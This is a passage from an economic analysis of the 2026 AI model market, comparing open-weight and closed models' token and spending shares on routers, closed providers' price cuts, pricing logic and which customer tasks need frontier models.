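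Reports differ on the open-weight share of tokens in April. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and the following month's edition both give 11%. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, which covers the September edition, gives 13%. The higher figure may be a correction, since Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, or it may count more developers. In the original April figures, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 87% of the tokens, which left 13% for everyone else. Vercel's open-weight share in the summer editions counted only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, and those four could have had 11% while smaller developers had the other 2%.

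Vercel published the 11% figure on the same basis as its June and July figures, so it is the right one to compare with them. The choice makes little difference to the trend, since the open-weight share rose fivefold between April and August if measured from 11%, and a little over fourfold if measured from 13%.

### From tokens to money

In June, open-weight models had 29% of the gateway's tokens and just under 4% of its spending. Other models had the remaining 71% of tokens and 96% of spending. Dividing each group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its average price relative to the gateway as a whole:

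open-weight: 4 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.14

all others: 96 ÷ 71 ≈ 1.35

0.14 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.10

An open-weight token therefore brought in at most about a tenth as much as any other token. In *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) did the same calculation for August and found that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one. The table below shows this calculation for each month with figures for both shares.

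| Router and period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price of an open-weight token, with other tokens at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June | 29% | under 4% | at most 0.10 |
| Vercel, July | 36% | 8.6% | 0.17 |
| Vercel, August | 56% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Vercel, September | 71% | 23% | 0.12 |
| OpenRouter, late September | 60% | 26% | 0.23 |

The "other" group in June and July included some open-weight models, because Vercel counted a token as open-weight only if one of the four Chinese developers served it from its own machines. GLM-5.2 tokens served by an American host went into the other group, as did tokens from Alibaba's Qwen and from Google's and OpenAI's open-weight models. The true open-weight share in June was therefore higher than 29%. Removing these cheap tokens from the other group would also leave the closed tokens with a higher average price.

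Vercel calculates spending by valuing every request at the provider's published price, because some customers use their own accounts with a provider and only pass the traffic through Vercel. A large company that has negotiated 30% off Claude is therefore recorded as paying full price. Such discounts would make the real price difference smaller than the table suggests.

July's increase in the open-weight share of spending matters more for closed providers than the larger increase in tokens. From April to June, DeepSeek gained a great deal of token volume but almost no revenue. In July, the open-weight share of spending more than doubled, and over 90% of the growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Their models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel considers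 them the first open-weight models to take over a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do.

The combined spending share of the four largest American laboratories fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, and Google accounted for most of that loss. Anthropic, which had just put Fable 5 back on sale with its classifiers and 30-day data retention, rose from 61% to 65%. Because Anthropic had the most conspicuous safeguards, its gain is evidence against safeguards being the main cause of the summer's shift in share. Anthropic might still have gained more without them.

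### How a share can fall while sales rise

A provider that sells 80 of the 100 tokens bought in a market has a share of 80%. If the market grows to 250 tokens and the provider sells 100 of them, its share drops to 40% even though its sales rise by a quarter. Headlines about the drop would be accurate, but the provider would have kept its existing business and won only part of the new business.

Anthropic was in this position in July. Its share of the gateway's tokens fell from 32% to 29.8%, but total tokens grew by 59%. If June's total is set at 100, Anthropic processed 32 in June and about 47 in July, an increase of nearly half. Its sales at list price rose by about 46%.

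Google, by contrast, lost traffic as well as share. Its share fell from 24% to 10.7% in a month when the market grew by more than half. On the same scale, its traffic fell from 24 tokens to 17, a drop of about 29%. Most of the lost share went to DeepSeek. This is the clearest case in the router data of customers moving existing work from a closed provider to an open-weight one. The work was mostly cheap consumer traffic, such as personal assistants.

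OpenRouter's growth shows the same thing over a longer period. Walker reports that the router processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025, at an average of $0.77 per million, and 164 trillion a week in late September 2026, at $0.14. Multiplying volume by price gives weekly spending of about $385,000 in January 2025 and $23 million in September 2026. Closed models received 74% of the later amount, or $17 million a week, which is more than 40 times what customers spent on all models in January 2025.

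By October 2026, Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway had halved since December, to about 32%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. It had still been 64% in August. Such a steep fall in two months could reflect a change in what Vercel counts, perhaps the inclusion of more spending on images, video or speech. But a wholesale change of method would probably have altered the December figure too, and that still works out at about 64%, in line with earlier editions.

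If the fall is real, growth in the market may not have made up for it. To keep Anthropic's sales through the gateway steady, total spending there would have had to double between August and October, growing about 41% a month. Spending grew by 27% in June and 37% in July. At July's rate, Anthropic's sales would have fallen by about 6% over the two months.

Even then, the money did not necessarily go to open-weight models. OpenAI had about 15% of spending in October, so more than half went to companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. These included the Chinese laboratories but also Google, which had just released Gemini 4 Argon.

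### What surveys and payment records show

Surveys of large companies in 2025 produced very different results. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders at startups and large enterprises and found that closed models ran 87% of their workloads. The open share had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months, and DeepSeek accounted for 1% of use. The sample was small, and Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranked first. The survey also predates every model that did well on the routers in the summer of 2026, so it is best read as a baseline.

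Ramp, which issues corporate cards and handles invoices, has billing data from 70,000 companies (Willison, 2026). In June 2026, 42.4% of businesses in its index paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI, according to Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Ramp cannot directly see which businesses used Chinese or other open-weight models, so as a proxy it counts payments to model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models through one account. Among businesses that spent anything on AI, 5.8% paid such a platform, up from 4.5% in January.

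In June, the median platform user's AI bill came to $248 per employee, roughly 23 times the figure for the median business among all those buying AI. Almost all the platform users also paid for closed models, with 93.2% using Anthropic and 85.8% using OpenAI. Econ Lab concludes that the platforms do not appear to be replacing either company, and that cheaper models may be letting these firms do more with AI.

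The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that cuts its spending on Claude from $100,000 a month to $20,000 and sends the rest of its work to GLM-5.2 still counts as an Anthropic customer in Ramp's data. The platform users' median spending rose 21% from May to June, which suggests that they were adding to their existing AI use and not just replacing it, but the spending figure combines payments to every AI provider.

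Counting firms is even more misleading because spending is concentrated. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% of spenders in Ramp's data supply about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, and that they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. If they cut spending evenly across all their providers and their staff numbers held steady, that revenue would fall by about 8% without any customer leaving. Frontier models' share of use among Ramp's customers also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Some of that use may have moved to cheaper closed models, since not all closed models are frontier models.

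Vercel's own count of customers falls between the two extremes. About one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, whichever company served it. GLM-5.2's number of customers grew much faster than its tokens in the first two weeks, which would make sense if many teams were trying the model but few had yet moved serious work to it. In October the four models used by the most paying teams were all closed models from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 26%, followed by two versions of the cheap Haiku model and Opus 5.5. A month earlier, open-weight models had taken 71% of the tokens on the same gateway.

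### Biases in the router data

Routers attract customers who want to switch. Someone who has settled on Claude has little reason to buy it through another company instead of directly from Anthropic. A router's customers are therefore among the least loyal buyers, and how quickly they change models is weak evidence of how quickly a bank with a two-year contract would.

Direct sales are also much larger than router sales. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with a little over 1 trillion on OpenRouter. OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then, but the $23 million a week that passed through it in September 2026 is less than 4% of Anthropic's average weekly revenue in the first half of that year, so even a real trend on OpenRouter could be too small to notice in Anthropic's accounts.

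Self-hosting biases the data in the other direction. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers sends nothing through a router and pays no model provider. The American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models, a share it aims to raise to 70% within a year, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull'AI open-weight*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Any of that work done on AT&T's own machines would be missing from Vercel's data and from Ramp's count of platforms. Router data may therefore overstate how fast typical customers are moving to open models, while missing some of the largest shifts.

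Discounts and free previews inflate token counts. Developers will send a free model large amounts of test traffic that they wouldn't pay for, and those tokens count the same as paid ones. Vercel advertised DeepSeek V4 Flash at 90% off until 11 August 2026 for subscribers who used it through the hosting company Novita. The effect on the open-weight share depends on how Vercel counted tokens. Under its July rule, tokens served by Novita did not count as open-weight, so the offer would have lowered the share if anything. If Vercel had begun to count by model in August, the offer would have raised it.

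Agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, distort the comparison between tokens and customers even more. An agent may read a file, run a program, read the result and try again, using tokens at every step. In April, 22% of requests on Vercel's gateway ended with the model calling an outside tool. Those requests used 59% of the tokens, about five times as many per request as the rest. Kimi K3, which Moonshot designed for long agent tasks, initially used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Kimi K2.5. One team moving a coding agent to Kimi K3 can therefore shift token share as much as a large number of people switching chatbots.

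### How much switching there is, and where it leads

In Menlo's survey from mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed providers in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither. Vercel's report on October 2026 appears to show far more switching. In the month after a model's use peaked, three quarters of the teams using it moved to another model, and six in ten of those chose one from a different laboratory.

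The two findings differ partly because new models came out in the year between them, and partly because they measure different behaviour. Menlo asked about replacing a supplier. On Vercel's gateway, teams with more than 10 million requests a month use 35 models on average, so a team can move a task from Claude to Kimi and still buy both. In July, three in five of the larger teams changed at least a quarter of their mix of models. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for individual tasks among customers who use routers. There is little evidence for whole companies, and most of it shows them adding open-weight models to the closed ones they already pay for.

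Customers who leave a closed provider may also keep switching between open-weight developers. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz found that the lead among open models on OpenRouter passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, then shifted again after releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Because switching is easy, a team that leaves Claude can also return when Anthropic releases something better.

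Many of the customers who moved away from Fable 5 in August stayed with Anthropic. Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten of the teams that had been using it cut back. More of those teams moved to Claude Opus 5 than to any other model, and Anthropic kept 64% of all spending on the gateway. Opus 5 costs about half as much per token as Fable 5, and its classifiers interrupt security work less often, so teams unhappy with either Fable 5's price or its classifiers would have had reason to choose it.

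## How cheap alternatives push down closed-model prices

A closed provider can lose revenue without losing a customer, as when teams moved from Fable 5 to the cheaper Opus 5. Where open-weight models cost less than closed ones (Premise 2), some customers have a reason to leave, and the provider has to limit what it charges those who stay.

### How an open-weight model limits closed prices

Customers get the same open-weight model from every host, so a host that charges much more than its rivals loses business. Competition therefore pushes the price toward serving cost, meaning the hardware, electricity and staff needed to answer requests. Hosts don't have to recover training costs, because the developer has already paid them. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash in July 2026, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, or 36% less.

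An open-weight model puts less pressure on closed-model prices when few companies can serve it. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3 for the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights, and the model's licence then required the largest hosts to negotiate an agreement. Computing capacity can also run short. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it could not meet demand, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

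Once the price is low, every buyer has a cheap alternative, including buyers who never use it. Suppose an insurer checks claims with a closed model, and each check saves it $2.00 in staff time. With no other model available, the provider could charge up to $2.00. Then an open-weight model comes out. It makes more mistakes, so its checks are worth only $1.70, but competition among hosts brings its price down to $0.10. The insurer could now gain $1.60 on every check by switching. To keep the insurer, the closed provider must leave it at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $0.40:

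highest closed price = open-weight price + (value of closed model − value of open-weight model)

$0.40 = $0.10 + ($2.00 − $1.70)

The provider has had to cut its price by 80% to keep a customer that has never tried the open-weight model. If moving to the new model would cost the insurer the equivalent of $0.15 a check, the provider could charge up to $0.55 instead of $0.40. Without that switching cost, if a safeguard's false positives reduce the value of the closed model's checks to $1.90, the limit falls from $0.40 to $0.30. The commercial gap would not include the revenue lost through this lower limit, because it compares revenue with and without the safeguard at the same price.

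However, providers usually set one price per model, even though customers value it differently. A retailer that sorts shoppers' messages might value the closed model only $0.02 more than the open-weight one, so it would pay at most $0.12. If the provider charges everyone $0.40, it loses the retailer, but if it cuts the price to $0.12, it gives up $0.28 on each of the insurer's checks. The provider can avoid this problem by selling several models of different strength and cutting the price of the weakest but not the strongest.

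### What the alternatives cost

Artificial Analysis measures how much each model costs per task in its own tests. In July 2026, the average was $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable 5. Fable cost about 69 times as much as DeepSeek's model but only about three times as much as Kimi. The table below gives each model's speed and the cost of running the firm's full set of tests on it, as Taboga recorded them.

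| Model | Kind | Cost of the full test set | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight from 27 July | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's list price, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, was 40% to 50% below Sol's. But Kimi used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median for other models, so running them all cost only 29% less than with Sol. It was also the slowest model in the table, which matters to programmers waiting for an answer.

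Premise 2 holds for the leading closed models but not for all closed models. Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost slightly less to test than GLM-5.2. So customers who care mainly about price can sometimes find a cheap closed model, especially now that closed providers have started cutting prices.

Customers do not always switch to a much cheaper model. Aubakirova and Midha compared models on OpenRouter and found almost no overall relationship between a model's price and its use. They concluded that closed providers can still charge more for critical work. This comparison probably understates how much customers care about price, since expensive models also tend to be better. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a study that followed one marketplace over time and found that the shares of open and closed models changed with their relative prices and capabilities.

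Taboga describes research on OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance, so Taboga thinks customers were also paying for reliability, integration with their other software and the chance to avoid a migration. These would all make the closed model more valuable to the insurer, but large enough savings can outweigh them. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

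### The price cuts of 2026

Buyers were already complaining about their bills before the price cuts began. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a consultant's account of a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

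OpenAI was the first to cut prices. On 30 July it reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%. It left the price of Sol, the most powerful, unchanged. It had launched all three models three weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). After the cut, Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, far less per token than GLM-5.2.

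On 10 August, in an update to *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Anthropic made the model's introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens permanent, dropping a planned September increase to $3 and $15. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15, so the list price fell by a third. However, Sonnet 5 splits text into tokens differently, and Willison reported that the same text takes about 30% more tokens. Processing the same documents therefore costs the equivalent of $2.60 and $13, about 13% less than with Sonnet 4.6. With the planned increase, it would have cost about 30% more.

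In September, Anthropic kept the base price of Fable 5.1 the same as Fable 5's but cut the price of cached input by 75%, Axios reported. Cached input is material the model has already processed and can reuse. An agent working on a large program may refer to the same files hundreds of times, so this cut can lower the bill considerably, but someone who asks short, unrelated questions saves nothing. Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 at 20% below the price of Opus 5. Anthropic estimated the typical saving at about 40%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

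| Date in 2026 | Model | Change | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | cut by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | cut by 20% | $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | planned increase dropped | $2 / $10 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | cached input cut by 75% | $10 / $50 (unchanged) |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 20% below Opus 5 | $4 / $20 |
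| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 20% below Fable 5.1 | $8 / $40 |

Closed providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found only one case of a closed provider changing a model's price after launch. Providers normally lowered prices by releasing a new model, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's July cuts therefore need more explanation than most price cuts.

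### Chinese competition, efficiency or rivalry among closed providers

The Business Times' *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* attributes the cuts to Chinese competition, noting that GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens when Sonnet 5 cost $10. OpenAI gave a different reason in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying it was passing on savings from more efficient models and software. Work on the low-level code that runs the model had helped cut serving costs by 20%, and separate experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient.

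If both gains apply in full and do not overlap, serving cost falls to 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70% of its earlier level. A 30% saving would cover the price cut to Terra but not the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI gave these figures as examples and also credited years of earlier improvements, but improvements made before the launch cannot explain why the price fell three weeks after it. Either OpenAI became much more efficient at serving Luna in those weeks, or the launch price included a large margin that OpenAI then gave up.

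Competition would explain that decision, and the size of each cut fits the insurer and retailer example. OpenAI made its largest cut to the price of Luna, the model that cheap open-weight models come closest to in quality, and did not cut Sol's price. Instead, it used Sol's efficiency gains to offer an option with up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price. The pressure on Luna more likely came from DeepSeek than from Kimi K3. Kimi came out two weeks before the cut, but it cost $3 and $15, well above Luna's original price of about $1 and $6.

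For more expensive models, closed providers may have been responding to one another. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* reported that Anthropic cancelled the planned price increase for Sonnet 5 less than two weeks after OpenAI's cuts, without explaining why. At $3 and $15, Sonnet would have cost 50% more than Terra for input and 25% more for output. At $2 and $10, it matched Terra on input and was cheaper on output. *Anthropic and OpenAI roll out cheaper models amid intensifying AI race* (Singh, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, within hours of Opus 5.5, at half the promotional prices of the GPT-5.6 models. Google planned to raise the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon to $4 and $20 on 1 December, the same price as Opus 5.5. It would have had little reason to plan this increase if it expected Chinese models to keep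 driving prices down.

Anthropic also made its largest recent cut to Opus well before the summer of 2026. In November 2025 it launched Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25 per million input and output tokens, two thirds below the price of Opus 4. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* attributed the cut to growing price pressure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not exist yet, though DeepSeek had been selling cheap models for more than a year.

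Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of competition and technical progress in the longer price record. They combined historical prices with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a test, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. Since anyone can host an open-weight model, they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of computing and falls mostly because technology improves. Prices that fall faster than this suggest that profit margins are shrinking.

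For the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of achieving a given score on a graduate-level science test fell 5.3-fold a year, compared with 4.6-fold for open-weight models alone. On competition mathematics, the figures were 11.7 and 4.7. Dividing the first figure in each pair by the second gives an extra fall of about 1.2-fold a year in science and 2.5-fold in mathematics, which could be the effect of competition. Technical progress was therefore the larger influence on prices in both subjects. However, the margins of error are wide. In mathematics, the 90% range was 5.3 to 25.9 for all models and 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight ones, so the data do not rule out a competitive effect of zero. The data also end in November 2025, before the price cuts in the table.

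*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market. Flagship prices showed almost no trend. Du sorted models into these groups partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap enough would have dropped out of its group, which may hide some of the decline in flagship prices. A statistical test put the sharpest break in the trend in May 2024, and Du interprets the break as the start of price competition. DeepSeek launched V2 that month at $0.14 per million input tokens, but OpenAI also launched GPT-4o at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4, so the date does not show which company started the competition.

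Efficiency gains made OpenAI's price cuts affordable, and cheap open-weight models best explain why it cut Luna's price so much. For Sonnet and Opus, rivalry among closed providers explains the timing at least as well. The two kinds of competition also reinforce each other. If DeepSeek's prices force OpenAI to cut Luna's price, Luna becomes a cheap alternative for Anthropic's customers, including those who would never use a Chinese model.

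### A formal model of matching a rival's price

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse what an established developer should do when it expects a cheaper rival. In their model, the developer sells to one customer, a company that builds an application on its AI. The developer has no competitor in the first period. In the second, a rival offers an equally capable model at a fixed low price, and the customer chooses between them.

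In the first period, the developer sets a high or low price and decides how much to make open, from documentation to downloadable weights. Openness helps the customer adapt the model and so use it more, but some of what the developer shares, such as published tools, also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because the customer would lose some of what it has learned about getting good results. The customer stays if the benefit of its experience is at least as large as the help that openness gives the rival.

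The developer then has three strategies. It can "harvest" by charging the high price with full openness and accepting that the customer will leave. It can "defend" by charging the high price but publishing less. Or it can "dominate" by charging the low price from the start. The customer then uses the model heavily and gains enough experience with it to stay, even though the developer publishes more than under "defend".

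One of the paper's illustrations sets the high price at 2 and the low price at 0.8 per unit of use. Working through its equations gives these results:

| Strategy | First period: price × use | Second period: price × use | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2 × 12.4 = 24.8 | customer leaves | 24.8 |
| Defend | 2 × 10.5 = 21.1 | 0.8 × 18.8 = 15.0 | 36.1 |
| Dominate | 0.8 × 12.7 = 10.2 | 0.8 × 19.7 = 15.8 | 25.9 |

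Defending brings in the most revenue in this case. The customer stays, but the developer has to cut its price by 60% in the second period to match the rival's. The customer then uses the model 78% more, partly because the customer has gained experience and the developer has published more by then. Revenue from the customer still falls by 29%.

Xu and colleagues choose assumptions under which the developer must match its rival's low price. They treat the two models as equally capable, fix the rival's price at the low level and limit the value of experience, so the customer would leave if the developer charged the high price. A closed provider with a better model could charge more, as in the insurer's case. The analysis is therefore most relevant to routine work, where customers see little difference between models. Xu and colleagues also find that a law requiring full openness could raise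 prices in some cases, because a developer that can no longer keep the customer has no reason to offer a low price early on.

### How investors reacted to cheap rivals

Share prices offer some evidence of which companies investors expected to lose from cheaper Chinese models. Taboga compared the market's reaction to DeepSeek-R1, from 24 to 27 January 2025, with its reaction to Kimi K3, from 15 to 17 July 2026. The American market as a whole fell by almost the same amount each time, with the S&P 500 down 1.5% in both periods and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 down 3.0% in the first and 3.1% in the second.

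Different companies lost most after each release. After R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0%. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek's reported training costs were also very low, so investors worried that AI would need fewer chips. After Kimi K3, Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while Zhipu AI, the listed company behind Z.ai, lost 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not yet listed their shares, fell 1.8% and 5.0%.

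Taboga concludes that investors saw Kimi K3 as another supplier at existing prices, not as a sign that AI had become much cheaper to produce. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had until then been the highest-scoring open-weight model, so Kimi took away its main advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI had other advantages, such as coding tools and established business customers. The losses fit the price formula, because Z.ai and MiniMax differed least from Kimi.

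But share prices over a few days cannot show how much of the movement a new model caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures for Anthropic and OpenAI traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades can move the price. Taboga treats the results as a description of what happened, not an estimate of the models' effect.

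### Why Anthropic's sales rose as prices fell

Anthropic's revenue grew from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express, which used the company's revised prospectus. That 47% increase is slightly more than the 45% implied by earlier figures but far below the second quarter's 145%. The increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

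Anthropic's list-price cuts can explain little of this slowdown. Opus 5.5 was available for only the last nine days of the quarter, and the cheaper cached input applied for only a month. The move from Fable 5 to Opus 5 could have mattered more, because customers who switched paid half as much per token even though neither model's price changed.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its operating costs therefore rose 66%, from about $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose 47%. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out some expenses, was still 11%, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by thezvi. Price pressure may have contributed to the loss by holding back revenue, but the published totals do not separate its effect from that of spending on computing power and research.

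A provider's revenue can grow while its prices fall if customers use enough more. To keep its revenue the same, it needs to sell 25% more tokens after a 20% price cut and five times as many after an 80% cut. According to an estimate by the research firm Morningstar, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to $0.50 in autumn 2026. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. But total spending includes money that goes to Anthropic's rivals, so it could grow while Anthropic's revenue shrank.

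Profit can also fall while revenue stays steady. Suppose a provider sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $4 to serve each one, leaving $600. It then cuts the price to $8 and sells 125 units. Revenue is still $1,000, but serving costs have risen from $400 to $500, leaving $500. To avoid this, the provider also has to cut the cost of serving each unit.

Anthropic's customers also keep buying newer models. Gundlach and colleagues found in their data that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but the cost of running the best model at the time rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. A company that always uses the newest Claude may therefore spend more every year, while one that needs only last year's quality can buy it for much less. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so it depends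 heavily on customers continuing to upgrade.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". If the difference in value to the insurer between the two models shrank from $0.30 to $0.05 a check, the closed provider could charge only $0.15, even if the open-weight price stayed at $0.10. But Anthropic still had a capability lead when it lowered the price of its strongest general-release model by 20% in November, and after the cut Fable 5.2 still cost four times as much per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

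Anthropic has less room than many companies to adjust if the warning comes true. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Customers can reduce their use when they want, but according to the prospectus, Anthropic must expand its customer base and revenue rapidly to pay for these commitments.

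## Which customers need the best model and which do not

Anthropic can charge much more than Moonshot only while enough customers have work that needs the stronger model. These customers form a segment, which is a group of customers or tasks with similar needs and willingness to pay. One company can belong to several segments because it may want the strongest model for one job and the cheapest for another.

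### Four groups of tasks

Two questions help predict whether safeguards will affect what a customer buys: whether the task needs the strongest model available, and whether it falls in an area that safeguards restrict. The answers give four groups.

| Example | Needs the strongest model | In a restricted area | What the customer should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising customer emails | no | no | the cheapest adequate model, open or closed |
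| A software project lasting several days | yes | no | the strongest closed model on general sale |
| Basic security questions | no | yes | the cheapest adequate model that answers them |
| Finding unknown flaws in software | yes | yes | a closed model with fewer restrictions, if the provider approves the customer |

Customers choose a model for summarising emails on price, and safeguards don't affect the choice. A company with a long software project has good reason to pay for the strongest model, because small errors compound over many steps. Classifiers aimed at hacking and biology should rarely interrupt its work.

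Basic security questions, such as how a published flaw works and how to patch it, add little to L, the revenue lost because of a safeguard. Customers don't need the strongest model for these questions, so they have little reason to pay for Fable, and much of this work would go to a cheap model even without the classifiers.

A company searching for unknown software flaws would gladly pay for a closed model, and safeguards can interfere with its work. But open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than on average, so the company has few good alternatives. Customers with basic questions have many good alternatives, but price already gives them a reason to leave closed models.

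Some tasks stop needing the best model as open-weight models improve. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared models on a security benchmark of 50 tasks and found that open-weight models matched the strongest closed ones, with GLM-5.3-flash doing so for less than a tenth of the cost. The result depends on allowing the models enough messages. The benchmark normally stops a model after 70, which cut off DeepSeek-v4-flash on 12 of the 50 tasks, while a limit of 250 cut off none. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in score mean little, but the comparison suggests that some professional security work no longer needs the best model.

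### How spending divides by task

In August 2026, Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories on OpenRouter, according to The Business Times. American models led most of the others, even though eight of the ten most-used models over the previous month, measured by tokens, were Chinese. Kendra Schaefer, head of digital research at Trivium China, told the newspaper that there was no single market for AI models. In her view, American developers had started using Chinese models partly because the United States had no good product in the "controllable and cheap market segment".

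The count weights small and large categories equally, so it cannot show how much money the seven categories represent. OpenRouter also classifies only a sample of requests and excludes those it cannot assign to a task. Some American models are open-weight, so a category led by an American model is not necessarily led by a closed model.

Aubakirova and Midha found the same division in older OpenRouter data, from 2025. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of that period. Alibaba's Qwen models were an exception among the Chinese ones because programming made up 40% to 60% of their tokens.

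*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how capable a model customers chose for each kind of work. It averaged the models' scores on an Artificial Analysis index, weighted by tokens used. For the month to 6 December 2025, the average was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. At list prices, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation, though *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) points out that list prices can differ from what customers actually paid.

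Legal work cost only $0.16 per million input tokens, less than translation, although legal mistakes can be expensive. The subject of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs the best model, because the same subject can include both simple and difficult tasks. Legal work includes looking up a clause in a lease and planning a merger, and programming includes renaming a variable and rebuilding a payment system.

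*AgentFloor* (2026) compared small open-weight models with a frontier model on 30 tasks that required software tools, sorted by difficulty. Overall, their success rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% range from 4.0 points in one side's favor to 5.1 in the other's. The frontier model was clearly better at the hardest level, which required planning over many steps under constraints that applied throughout. The paper recommends using small open-weight models for the easier levels and keeping the frontier model for long plans.

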